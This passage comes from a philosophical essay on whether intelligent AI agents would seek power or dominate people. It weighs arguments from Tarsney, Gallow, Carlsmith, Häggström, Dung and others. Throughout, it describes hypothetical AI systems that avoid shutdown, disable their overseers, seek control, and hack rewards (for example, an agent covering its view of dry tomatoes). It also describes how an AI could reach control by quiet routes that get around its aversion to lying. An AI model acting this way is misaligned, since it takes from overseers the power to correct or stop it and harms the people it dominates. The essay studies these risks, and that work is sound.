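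Because of these trade-offs, Tarsney thinks that the usefulness of power often predicts little. Suppose four friends are picking one of four restaurants at random. One friend can either remove a restaurant, which gives the other three a one-in-three chance each, or raise one restaurant's chance to a half, which leaves the other three with a sixth each.

| | Strike one off | Raise one to a half |
|---|---|---|
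| She hates one restaurant (0) and loves the rest (1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| She loves one restaurant (1) and hates the rest (0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent who finds all but one outcome good wants the power to prevent the bad one, while an agent who finds only one outcome good wants the power to bring it about. Tarsney generalizes this example to prove that any ranking of options by power will either be unable to rank some options or sometimes wrongly predict what random agents will choose.

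The difficulty disappears if the friend can name the restaurant. She then gets an expected utility of 1 whether she is easy or hard to please. Tarsney calls the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty "absolute power", and no position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility. Nobody has absolute power in practice, but expected utility changes smoothly with the available probabilities, so being *nearly* certain of getting *nearly* anything is almost as good. An agent with a good chance of gaining this near-absolute power will therefore be tempted to seek it, unless the agent already expects to do very well or would have to give up too much in the attempt. The theorem predicts much less in a world where many agents keep one another in check, as people mostly do now.

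Even absolute power in this sense need not involve dominating anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that any of them could get whatever toppings she suggested. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody minds. None has control, though, because each gets her way only while the others are willing to give in. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one can usually gain power only if another loses some. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power means disempowering others, which is the question that matters most for domination.

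### Why Gallow and Tarsney reach different verdicts

Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis is "mostly false", with some grains of truth, while Tarsney thinks it contains "a non-trivial grain of truth". Both find that random agents favour keeping more options open, but they disagree partly about what needs proving. Tarsney defines power first, proves that agents tend to choose it, and then argues that survival and resources fit the definition. Gallow starts with survival and resources and asks whether random desires favour them in an arbitrary decision. He warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. Birthday candles are also useful in that sense, he says, provided carrying them has no downside, yet nobody expects superintelligent robots to carry them. Tarsney answers that his results are elementary but still informative, because they show when agents will give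 something up or take risks to gain power.

Tarsney and Gallow also differ about what an agent can care about. In Tarsney's model, two paths can lead to the same outcome, so one path can offer everything the other does and more. For Gallow, the way Sia got somewhere is part of the world it ends up in, and Sia may have preferences about that too. The traveller might love Paris but hate having bought the bigger ticket. If so, the bigger ticket no longer includes everything the smaller one offered, and Tarsney's inclusion and interiority never apply. Tarsney acknowledges that he hasn't dealt with agents that are averse to seeking power in itself. He suspects that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it just as likely to like power as to dislike it.

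When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* on an online forum, a reader objected that he was comparing the wrong things. Gallow's equal odds also hold between any two complete plans, but according to the reader, the convergence thesis is about what most of the *best* plans have in common. For example, an agent might be able to turn a thermostat up or down by one degree a day for ten days, or spend the first day on an improvement that lets it move the thermostat ten degrees a day for the other nine. An agent that wants as much heat as possible should make the improvement and go up 90 degrees, and one that wants as much cold as possible should make it and go down 90, so both of the best plans start with the improvement. Yet the odds are even between the plans "improve, then heat" and "heat without improving", as Gallow says, because the agent that wants heat prefers the first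 and the agent that wants cold prefers the second.

In an earlier reply to the same reader, Gallow said that two biases would oppose each other in a case like this. Plans that begin with gaining power may be more numerous, but they may also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger. The reader answered that making the world fully predictable and keeping the number of actions the same would remove both biases, and that agents would still begin by improving their technology.

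Even odds between plans don't rule out convergence, but the thermostat example works only because both agents care about temperature and nothing else. Gallow's third assumption allows an agent to love 90 degrees, hate 89, and care only on Tuesdays whether it used the improvement. The improvement would have no special appeal to such an agent. Some readers of the draft thought this assumption badly unrealistic, with some justification, since we would expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. People build AI agents to get results, and better tools help an agent get them. But people may also train an agent to care about how it gets results, and that could outweigh its reason to gain power.

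### What "promoting" a goal means

Bostrom's reasoning requires that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would *promote* almost any goal. The natural reading is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but we still need to say what we are comparing the action with. Sharadin shows that several simple answers fail and concludes that we have to compare it with another action. For example, almost whatever a man called Brett wants, cooking and eating people will promote his goals better than cooking and eating poison. This gives us no reason to fear Brett unless those are his only choices.

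The same goes for resources. Gathering extreme amounts rather than none would help with nearly every goal, but this is alarming only if an agent has to choose between everything and nothing. If it could also gather a moderate amount, choosing an extreme amount instead would be alarming, but that choice doesn't help with every goal. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin suggests, not entirely seriously, that if the danger came only from agents with no resources, we could remove it by giving them a basic income.

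Promotion can also be understood as how close an action brings the world to meeting a goal. If Sia wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, having counted 99 per cent is better than having counted half. Sharadin argues that this account doesn't support Bostrom's conclusion either.

The objection works well against the claim that *all* goals call for unlimited resources, but less well for goals with no natural end. An agent trying to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, for example, can always calculate more with more computers. Even a limited goal can give an agent some reason to gather more resources, as in Bostrom's example of 32 paperclips, though Sharadin expects such reasons to be very weak. So it matters a great deal how many of an AI's goals are open-ended, which we can't work out from the meaning of "promote".

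### Whether training produces random goals

The theorems start from ignorance about an agent's goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. One reader of Gallow's draft thought that "most goals" could only sensibly refer to how often actual training produces different goals. Gallow sets this question aside, and Tarsney says he has given no argument that real AI goals would be close to random. Turner and Tadepalli caution that a trained agent may not pursue the reward used to train it.

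Thorstad describes cases in which training produced the wrong goal. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but also came to collect keys as a goal in itself. When researchers put it in a place with plenty of keys, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. Another was supposed to keep tomatoes watered, but its reward depended on how many dry tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Nobody intended these goals, but they were hardly random, since collecting keys had gone along with success in training and the second agent's reward encouraged it to block its view of dry tomatoes.

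Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as AI systems gain broader experience. He asked GPT-4o, by now an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. Russell had described an AI that did this. GPT-4o answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it could identify what was wrong with the plan, an ability that many earlier thought experiments assumed a machine would lack. The answer is weaker evidence of what an AI would do in the middle of a long task, when nobody has asked it a moral question.

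Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar have tried to include training in the mathematics. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), they argue formally that an agent whose goal is compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is closer to real AI than allowing rewards to be rearranged freely, because the agent's record in training rules out many goals. But many goals can fit the same record, and what counts as "likely" still depends on how probable each of them is assumed to be.

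AI systems trained to do useful work might be more inclined to seek power than agents with random goals, unless their training also taught them when to stop. Companies want agents that can run a business or finish a month's programming without help, and an agent with such a job has much more use for money, computers and staying switched on than one whose only goal is to sit on a bench. The theorems would have little bearing on AI systems if training taught them to respect people's wishes as reliably as most children learn not to rob people.

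## Whether more intelligence brings more alternatives to domination

Suppose the bookkeeper takes over the bakery because she can see no other way to pay for her son's operation. A cleverer bookkeeper might have found one. She could have fought the insurer's refusal, applied to the hospital's hardship fund, or asked the owner for a loan. People often turn to force or fraud when they run out of ideas, and this makes a hopeful argument about superintelligence attractive:

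1. A more intelligent agent can find more ways to reach its goal.
2. Most of those ways don't involve dominating anyone.
3. So the more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to dominate others.

The first premise nearly follows if intelligence is skill at finding means to goals. The second is plausible for many goals, though it depends on how one counts. But the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because an agent doesn't choose its plan at random.

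### Zador's equation

Zador relied on this kind of counting in his 2019 exchange with Russell, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He wrote that the scenarios in which killing all humans would be a robot's best strategy were "probably close to a set of measure 0". A random draw has no chance of landing in such a set, an example of which is a single point on a dartboard. He later compared the robot's task to finding two numbers that add up to 4, and killing people to answering 642 and −638, which is correct but not natural, likely or good. He thought killing comes to mind so easily because it is one of the main solutions that humans default to.

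Russell held that disabling the human is the *optimal* solution in the model he described. If so, the number of other solutions doesn't matter, because an optimiser takes the best one.

This is hard to see in the equation because every pair that adds up to 4 is an equally good answer. Once somebody has a preference among the pairs, one of them can be best. Someone who wants the two numbers as close together as possible will pick 2 and 2, and someone who wants one number as large as possible, up to a limit of 642, will pick Zador's 642 and −638. The infinitely many other pairs don't affect either choice.

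In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with a good parody of such reasoning: most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, so this car probably won't work. Carlsmith uses it against people who think AI must be dangerous because most possible motives would make it dangerous. The parody also works against Zador, because a planning agent chooses among its plans, just as somebody chose how to arrange the car parts.

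Zador thought his force field around the off switch would "work just as well" as killing. If it worked *exactly* as well, the robot would have no reason to prefer violence, but exact ties are rare. Disabling the person was worth 0.99 to the coffee robot. The robot would therefore disable the person if using a force field lowered its payoff by 0.02, to 0.98, but would leave the person unharmed if the field lowered it by only 0.005, to 0.995. Even with the force field, nobody could switch the robot off, so the second premise is less secure for domination than for killing.

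The number of peaceful alternatives has some bearing on whether an agent will dominate if we know nothing about its values and treat them as random, as Gallow does. Suppose an agent has 99 peaceful plans and one domineering plan, and we draw each plan's value independently from the same distribution. The domineering plan then has a one in a hundred chance of being the best. But if greater intelligence makes both lists ten times longer, the agent has 990 peaceful plans and 10 domineering ones, and the chance that a domineering plan is best is still one in a hundred. Intelligence makes domination less likely in this model only if it increases the number of peaceful plans by a larger factor than the number of domineering ones.

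The count of plans is also somewhat arbitrary, since asking for a loan on Monday and asking for it on Tuesday could be one plan or two. And the values of real plans are not independent draws, because plans that give an agent control share the advantage of making its work harder for other people to interrupt afterwards.

### The gap between the best plans

It is better to compare the best plan of each kind. Carlsmith does this in the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, where "going rogue" means seeking power in harmful ways that people didn't intend. In his example, an employee could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She has an even chance of getting away with it, and would then have to live on the run. Her choice depends on how much she likes her present life, wants the money, minds lying and stealing, and dreads getting caught.

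A simpler version is enough here. Let *D* be the value to an agent of its best domineering plan, after allowing for the chance and the cost of failure. Let *P* be the value of its best peaceful plan, meaning one that doesn't give it unchecked power over others. Let *A* be its aversion to dominating. The agent dominates when

*D* − *A* > *P*.

If the domination plan is worth 90, the peaceful plan is worth 80, and the aversion to domination is 5, domination is worth 85 to the agent, and it dominates. If the value of the peaceful plan rises to 88, the agent leaves the others alone. The agent dominates when *D* − *P* > *A*, where *D* and *P* are the values of the domination and peaceful plans and *A* is the aversion.

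The formula doesn't include the number of plans. An agent could discover ten thousand more peaceful plans worth 80 or less and still dominate, while a single new plan worth 88 would change its decision. The cleverer bookkeeper leaves the bakery alone because one of her ideas, the loan, is nearly as good as taking over. Having more plans helps only because it makes a good one more likely.

Intelligence can improve plans to dominate as well as the alternatives. A more intelligent agent may be better at both earning money and stealing it. How the gap in effectiveness between the two kinds of plan changes depends on the agent's goal.

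| | Best domineering plan | Best peaceful plan | Gap | Choice with an aversion of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 80 | 10 | Dominates |
| Better peaceful plan | 90 | 88 | 2 | Refrains |
| Both of those plans triple in value | 270 | 264 | 6 | Dominates |
| Limited goal, nearly met either way | 99.5 | 99 | 0.5 | Refrains |

The tripled values would fit an agent with an open-ended goal, such as calculating digits of pi. As it becomes more skilful, it can calculate three times as many digits under either plan. The gap between the plans grows from 2 to 6 while the aversion stays at 5. Like the coffee robot's penalty for harm, the aversion is now too small to outweigh the gap.

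The last row describes an agent whose goal can be worth at most 100, such as curing one patient. Great skill brings both plans close to 100, which leaves little to gain from domination. This is the best case for the argument from more options, since greater intelligence makes the agent less likely to dominate. But the argument works only if the agent has some aversion to dominating, or if the peaceful plan is worth more. With no aversion, the agent will choose domination even if it is worth only 0.5 more. Carlsmith similarly argues that an AI that could take over the world very easily would need to see only *some* benefit in doing so.

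More options can also let an agent get around its inhibitions. Suppose an AI strongly dislikes lying. Its best plan for domination is worth 90, but the plan requires many lies, and the AI's dislike of them subtracts 30. That leaves 60, so the AI prefers a peaceful plan worth 80. The AI then becomes more intelligent and finds a way to gain the same control by quietly buying up companies. This plan is worth 87, and the AI's dislike of it subtracts only 2, so the AI now prefers it to the peaceful plan. The AI dislikes lying as much as before, but it can now gain control without all those lies. Carlsmith separates this danger from the danger that a takeover would almost certainly succeed, which would remove the AI's fear of failure.

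He thinks people might still block most of the routes if they had good control over an AI's inhibitions. They could make it averse to manipulation, to hacking, to anything people would immediately disapprove of, and to domination itself. The last aversion is harder to get around than an aversion to one method, but it would depend on what the AI counts as domination. An AI that counted only military force and coups might not object to buying the companies.

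### How good the peaceful plan is

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, the researcher Barnett expects AIs that don't share human goals to pursue them peacefully, by campaigning for legal rights, getting jobs and exchanging their labour for property. In the discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he argues that taking over the world could be easy and still not be worth it. As takeover becomes easier, its advantage over compromise may shrink, and an AI might calculate that takeover would leave it slightly worse off.

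Another participant thought the best peaceful alternative would be worth almost nothing to such an AI, because its values would hardly overlap with ours and people couldn't credibly promise it a share of the future. In the model, this is a dispute about *P*, and listing more peaceful plans can't settle it if all of them are bad by the AI's standards.

Barnett also objects that the usual argument for expecting takeover proves too much. Almost no one on Earth fully shares his values, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him. That is good evidence that different values don't have to lead to violence. But most people would end up worse off if they tried to seize power, so their good behaviour doesn't show what they would do if it were easy. As a comparison, Carlsmith points out that few people find it worth devoting their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most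 would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

Barnett's argument is about violent or unlawful takeovers, and he concedes that it doesn't cover a peaceful one in which people gradually hand over control. His critic imagined AIs that lobby politicians to legalise heat pollution, then fill the ocean floor with factories until the seas boil. Barnett would call that violent. A harder case for him is one in which AIs get jobs, obey every law and end up owning nearly everything. They might then have as much unchecked power over people as a conqueror would, so the plan he describes as an alternative to takeover might also end in domination.

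### Wolves, bees and horses

Zador added that killing other creatures is not a particularly common solution in the natural world. Some stronger animals leave weaker ones alone. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among herds of geladas, grass-eating monkeys related to baboons, and ignore young ones that would make an easy meal. Venkataraman, Kerby and Nguyen (2015), in *Solitary Ethiopian wolves increase predation success on rodents*, explain that the wolves gain more by hunting rodents among the geladas than they would by eating the young. According to Dartmouth's *Study: Wolves' Rodent Hunts Go Better Near Monkey Herds* (2015), wolves caught a rodent in 66.7 per cent of their attempts among geladas and 25 per cent of their attempts without them. The grazing monkeys may flush the rodents out or make wolves harder for the rodents to notice.

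A wolf therefore catches about 42 more rodents per hundred attempts when it hunts among the herd, and it would risk losing them if it ate a young gelada. The African Wildlife Foundation's *Monkeys and Wolves Make a Last Stand Together* reports that in eight years the researchers saw only one attack on a young gelada, which failed. The wolves fit the model well because peace with the monkeys benefits them more than violence would, even if they have no fondness for them.

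The study's term for the wolves is "foraging commensals", which means that they benefit from feeding near the geladas. The term doesn't imply that the geladas benefit too, though some people describe the relationship as a partnership in which the wolves protect the monkeys from other predators. The geladas can also leave. They didn't move in 68 per cent of encounters with wolves, but they always fled to the cliffs when aggressive domestic dogs appeared. A wolf therefore has to keep the herd's trust or hunt alone. People who had lost control to a superintelligence might have no way to escape it.

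The relationship between humans and bees is a closer analogy for a large difference in power. Bees can sting, and people could wipe out a great many of them, but people protect them because they pollinate crops. The stronger party still sets the terms, since beekeepers decide where the hives go and how much honey to take, and the bees can't negotiate. And if farmers could buy a machine that pollinated crops more cheaply, they would have one less reason to protect the bees.

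The horse population fell by more than 80 per cent from its peak around 1910, after cars arrived, according to *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some of the remaining horses still did useful work, and others survived because people loved them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would likewise find replacements for anything people could do for it. They write in *Its Favorite Things* that "humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem". In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky adds that a weaker group's labour may be worth less to a stronger group than the land the weaker group lives on.

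The argument from more options can therefore also support the opposite conclusion, because the intelligence that lets an agent find new ways to work with people can also let it find ways to do without them. An AI that relies on people to run power stations and make chips can't do without them yet, even if robots would eventually do that work better. Unlike horses, people can also learn new trades, own property and anticipate the danger. But these advantages help only as long as the stronger party can't override them.

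Evidence from living animals may also be biased towards successful partnerships. We can observe the wolves and the geladas because both still exist. Species that stood in a stronger neighbour's way and had nothing to offer it may have disappeared before anyone could study the relationship. We can therefore learn from surviving partnerships that such arrangements are possible, but not how often they arise when one side is much stronger.

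### Could refrain, would refrain

An agent with more options *could* refrain from domination. This is enough to refute the claim that intelligence makes domination inevitable, because one agent whose best peaceful plan beats its best domineering plan is a counterexample, however intelligent it is. But it doesn't show that the agent *would* refrain. For example, if a clever embezzler had honest ways to raise the money, that is a reason to blame her more, not evidence that she is innocent.

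Thorstad takes Gallow's work to show that predictions of harmful power-seeking require substantial assumptions about what AI agents want, but predictions of peace require such assumptions too.

There are three main candidates for the missing reason. Greater intelligence might change what an agent wants, and so how much it values each plan. Cooperation might be so beneficial that the best peaceful plan gets the agent more than domination could, as it does for the wolves. Or the agent might show restraint, giving up a real gain because its aversion to dominating others outweighs it.

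## Whether understanding changes what an agent wants

The bookkeeper might drop her plan to take over the bakery because she learns that it is deep in debt and owning it won't pay for her son's operation. She might also drop the plan because she comes to see that it is wrong. A cleverer bookkeeper is more likely to notice the debt, and anyone who needs money has a reason to avoid a bankrupt business. It is much less clear that cleverness would help her see that the plan is wrong, or that seeing this would stop her.

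### Hume and Kant on reason and desire

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason is "the slave of the passions". He held that people use reason to learn facts and work out how to get what they want, but that only a desire can move them to act. He wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. He allowed that reason can end a desire that rests on a mistake, such as wanting to own a bakery without knowing it is bankrupt. On his view, then, a more intelligent agent would dominate others only when doing so served its goals, and would be better at it.

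Immanuel Kant thought that people could also use reason to work out what to aim at. In his example, a man who needs money considers borrowing it by promising a repayment he knows he'll never make. If everyone short of money did this, nobody would believe such promises, so he can't consistently want everyone to do it. Kant held that this gives the man a reason to be honest whatever he desires. Müller and Cannon read Kant as expecting more rational agents to have both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it.

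Kant based morality on reason, but he didn't claim that intelligent beings would always behave well. He contrasted a "holy will", which can want only what reason requires, with the human will, which is often drawn by inclination to want something else. A superintelligence could understand Kant's moral law better than he did and still lack a holy will, so it could still want things that reason forbids.

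The philosopher Alan Gewirth offered a more recent argument of this kind in 1978. He argued that every agent must claim a right to freedom and some well-being, because it needs them to pursue any goal. It can base that claim only on being an agent, so to be consistent it must grant every other agent the same right. If he is right, a superintelligence that dominated people would be contradicting itself. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, reports that the researcher A. Kornai considers this a worthwhile starting point for work on AI morality. The argument is weakest where it moves from needing something to claiming a right to it. A chess player may need her opponent to overlook a threat, but she doesn't think he has a duty to do so. An AI could likewise protect its own freedom without claiming a right to it.

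According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He says the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate action. It could still be true if moral beliefs motivated an agent to some extent, as long as another desire could be strong enough to outweigh them.

### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon think that the usual case for fearing AI depends on an ambiguity. In outline, the case goes like this:

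1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They accept both premises, but each in a different sense of "intelligence". A machine would escape human control if it had *general* intelligence, meaning the broad abilities of a human being to a much greater degree. Any goal can be combined with *instrumental* intelligence, meaning only skill at finding means. An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through is invalid. For example, if people who own banks are rich and Ann owns the river bank behind her house, it doesn't follow that Ann is rich.

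The argument is valid if "intelligence" has the same meaning in both premises, but they argue that one of the premises is then false. Suppose it means general intelligence. People can step back from their goals and ask whether they are worth having, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide that it was a waste of a life. A machine with greater abilities should also be able to question its goals, so it is no longer obvious that it could have any goal at all.

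Suppose instead that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both claims. Chess programs already have superhuman skill of this kind, and they are harmless because they consider nothing except the board. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to consider more than the board and work out that it could win more games by seizing computers or disabling its opponents. An adult playing chess with a small child also considers more than the board, and may let the child win because the point is to have fun. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could consider such a wide range of means would never reflect on its goals.

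Müller and Cannon give the example of an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. People who fear AI expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and perhaps to rob a bank so that it can bribe its opponent, but they don't expect it to think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to expect the first thought but not the second. They still believe that a very capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they allow that someone may yet find a sound version of the argument.

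Their version is stronger than a warning about AI requires. There is a risk if superintelligent AI *might* escape human control and great intelligence is compatible with even a few dangerous goals that developers could accidentally give it.

### Able to change, with no motive to

The mathematician Olle Häggström denies that the argument needs two kinds of intelligence. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he says he can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He agrees that the Go program could consider every thought on Müller and Cannon's list. But an intelligent agent doesn't accept every thought it considers, and a very intelligent one is especially unlikely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether the program would accept that killing everyone is bad depends on what "bad" means.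 The program will reject the claim if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go". If it means "leaves less pleasure in the world", the program will accept the claim but won't change what it does, because it was never trying to increase pleasure.

Müller and Cannon listed four ways in which an intelligent agent might keep a terrible goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but never do so. It might reflect and never change anything, or change its goals and not act on the new ones. Häggström rules out the first, because a superintelligence can do anything people can, and the last, because an AI's goals are simply whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect, but expects that it would hardly ever change its final goal as a result.

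An agent can only compare two goals by the standard of the goals it already has. Take an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If something prompts it to consider protecting ecosystems instead, it will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, and that is nearly always its current one. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI kidnaps the first one, threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI starts to care about ecosystems, and offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of paperclips if it does. The first AI then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

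The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever paperclip maximiser couldn't outgrow its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This is true by definition, but it leaves open which of the two goals a real AI would have. Häggström admits that his answer is a little circular, since it assumes that completely stable final goals are possible.

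His reasoning also works best for an agent that wants only one thing. Suppose a father wants his daughter to become a doctor and to be happy. When he sees how miserable she is at medical school, he stops wanting her to be a doctor. He has judged one of his wishes by another, which the paperclip maximiser can't do. An AI trained on human writing may have many values, so reflection might well change what it wants. It might give up a wish for control that conflicted with its respect for people, or give up some of that respect if it decided that people would be healthier and safer under its control.

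Dung (2024) defends a position close to Häggström's in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. He accepts that a superintelligence might reason about morality better than anyone and write excellent ethics papers. But the orthogonality thesis is about what an agent wants, and an AI that wants only paperclips has no motive to act on the conclusions in its papers.

Human beings seem to be a counterexample, since they sometimes change what they want for its own sake. Dung suggests that our final goals may really be biological drives, like those for food and oxygen, which reasoning does not remove. This makes people look more rigid than they are. Somebody who loses her religious faith may stop wanting things she had wanted for their own sake, even though her biological drives have not changed. Dung's other reply is better. He argues that AI systems are very different from humans, and that their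 goals may come from a process that has little to do with their reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule rates a system's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers can train very skilful systems on almost any scoring rule, including silly ones. Some video-game systems, for example, have learned to go round in circles forever, collecting points, instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves it open whether developers could also use any scoring rule to train a system that handles the whole range of real-world tasks.

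### If there are moral facts

Hume's view has a well-known difficulty. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt, that he will feel it, and that Tuesday is only a name. He has made no factual mistake, yet his preference seems irrational. If so, some desires are irrational in themselves, and wanting nothing but paperclips, or control, could be among them.

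A more intelligent agent would not necessarily lose such desires. Parfit's man could be a brilliant physicist and still have his preference. Someone who calls that preference irrational is criticising him, not predicting that he would lose it if he were cleverer.

To turn the criticism into a prediction, we need further assumptions. Dung finds the following argument in the work of Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*:

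1. Some things are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks about them (moral realism).
2. These moral truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism).
4. A superintelligence would therefore be motivated to do what is right.

Häggström later called this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but concedes that, if true, it would defeat most of his own reasoning about paperclips. He therefore thinks this possibility should lower our estimate of the danger somewhat, but not to zero.

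The assumptions are fairly popular. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, which included these answers from specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is:

| | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean towards the opposite | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% | 11.40% |
| Moral internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% | 16.74% |

If answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 27 per cent of these specialists would hold both views (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably smaller. Many internalists also hold only a weaker version, on which moral judgements motivate psychologically normal people, or motivate people unless something else outweighs those judgements. On this version, moral knowledge might give an AI some aversion to dominating people, but the AI would still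 dominate them if it stood to gain enough.

Dung grants the strong version but argues that it offers no reassurance about superintelligence. An amoralist can say exactly what morality requires but doesn't care. Strong internalists accept that such people could exist, but say that when an amoralist calls something wrong, she isn't making a genuine moral judgement, because genuine ones motivate. This is like a rule that nobody counts as a real football fan unless she minds when her team loses. A woman who knows every result since 1950 and never minds is not a real fan under this rule, but neither the rule nor learning more results will make her mind. Similarly, if a superintelligence declared that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, strong internalists would say that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

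An AI that was brilliant at strategy, engineering and persuasion but lacked genuine moral judgement could still be dangerous. Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity if it were superior merely in the areas that matter strategically. An optimist could reply that a superintelligence outdoes people at everything, including moral judgement, and so is moral by definition. But under that definition, the AI without moral judgement wouldn't count as a superintelligence, and it would be just as dangerous.

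The moral truth might also turn out to permit domination, or even require it. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that the right thing to do is to maximize pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on this would have a strong reason to rearrange all available matter, including human brains, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests setting aside the Milky Way for people and giving up almost everything else to produce pleasure. Less exotically, Plato may have been right that the wisest should rule. A superintelligence would then take charge because it understood morality, and people would be unable to remove it.

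Moral reflection may also have more than one possible end point. Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we picture an agent's goals as changing while it reflects, and ask where they could settle. If the orthogonality thesis is right, they could settle almost anywhere, and if the Tall Order is right, only on the moral truth. The possibility of several end points lies between these views. Patriots from two rival countries, for example, might each think about politics for a hundred years, drop many foolish opinions, and still put their own country first. Developers would then have less freedom to choose an AI's goals than Bostrom supposes, but the goals they started it with would still matter a great deal.

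### Understanding people and caring about them

Understanding other people helps an agent predict what they will do, but it doesn't settle what the agent wants from them. Suppose a woman notices that an old man on her street is lonely and begins to ring him every Sunday. A swindler notices too, and rings every Sunday so that he will trust her with his savings. Both women come to understand him equally well, which raises each one's chance of persuading him to do something from 30 to 80 per cent. The friend is now much more likely to get him to see a doctor about his cough, and the swindler is much more likely to get his money.

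Learning about others sometimes changes how people treat them. A cook may stop boiling lobsters alive once she hears that they probably feel pain, because she already hates causing it. The same fact won't change what another cook does if she has never cared about pain.

The philosopher Peter Railton suspects that intelligence and moral sensitivity are hard to separate in practice. In a 2020 chapter that Dung discusses, he proposes that people learn to respond to a situation's moral features and its other features through interdependent processes. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths, who lack ordinary moral concern, also have cognitive deficits. If artificial systems learn in a similar way, moral sensitivity could come with high general intelligence by default and be hard to remove without damaging a system's other abilities.

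Dung again replies that moral ability is not moral motivation. This reply is too quick, because Railton writes about being "appropriately responsive" to what matters ethically. A swindler who detects loneliness to exploit it is responsive to it, but not appropriately. Railton's idea is better understood as a claim about how learning works, which only evidence can settle.

Some of the evidence counts against Railton's view. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite research on people with psychopathy who are highly intelligent and understand moral norms quite well, but don't feel moved to follow them. They also point out that more capable AI models tend to match human moral intuitions more closely, but only because developers work hard to make them do so. A capable model without this training, or one retrained to remove its effects, doesn't behave the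 same way. If skill and concern were as closely connected as Railton suggests, removing the concern should also seriously damage the skill.

### The timing problem

Häggström and Dung both rely on the idea, also found in Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, that an agent has a reason to keep its present goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis is only about means-rationality. They argue that in dropping a goal, an agent never fails to take a required means to a goal it still has.

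In an online discussion of the paper, a critic simplified one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a certain button on the first day. She doesn't press it, but she still wants a blue wall that day, so she paints half of it. The next day she no longer wants the wall blue, so she has no reason to continue. According to Southan and his colleagues, she was not irrational on either day.

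The way philosophers think about means and ends gives this some support. Someone who wants to get fit and believes that this takes exercise, but doesn't intend to exercise, is being incoherent. On one influential account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes, she can resolve this by deciding to exercise, by ceasing to believe that exercise is necessary, or by giving up on getting fit. On this account, dropping the goal works as well as the other two options, although according to the entry, critics don't think all three are equally rational.

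The critic replied that Marian's mistake happens on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she knows she won't get one unless she goes on wanting it. Southan and his colleagues had foreseen this reply and called it the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to give up something you will need for your goal, but they make an exception when what you give up is the goal itself, because by the time the wall is left unfinished, finishing it is no longer Marian's goal. The critic answered that failing to take the necessary means to your goal is irrational whether or not you still care about the goal when you fail to achieve it.

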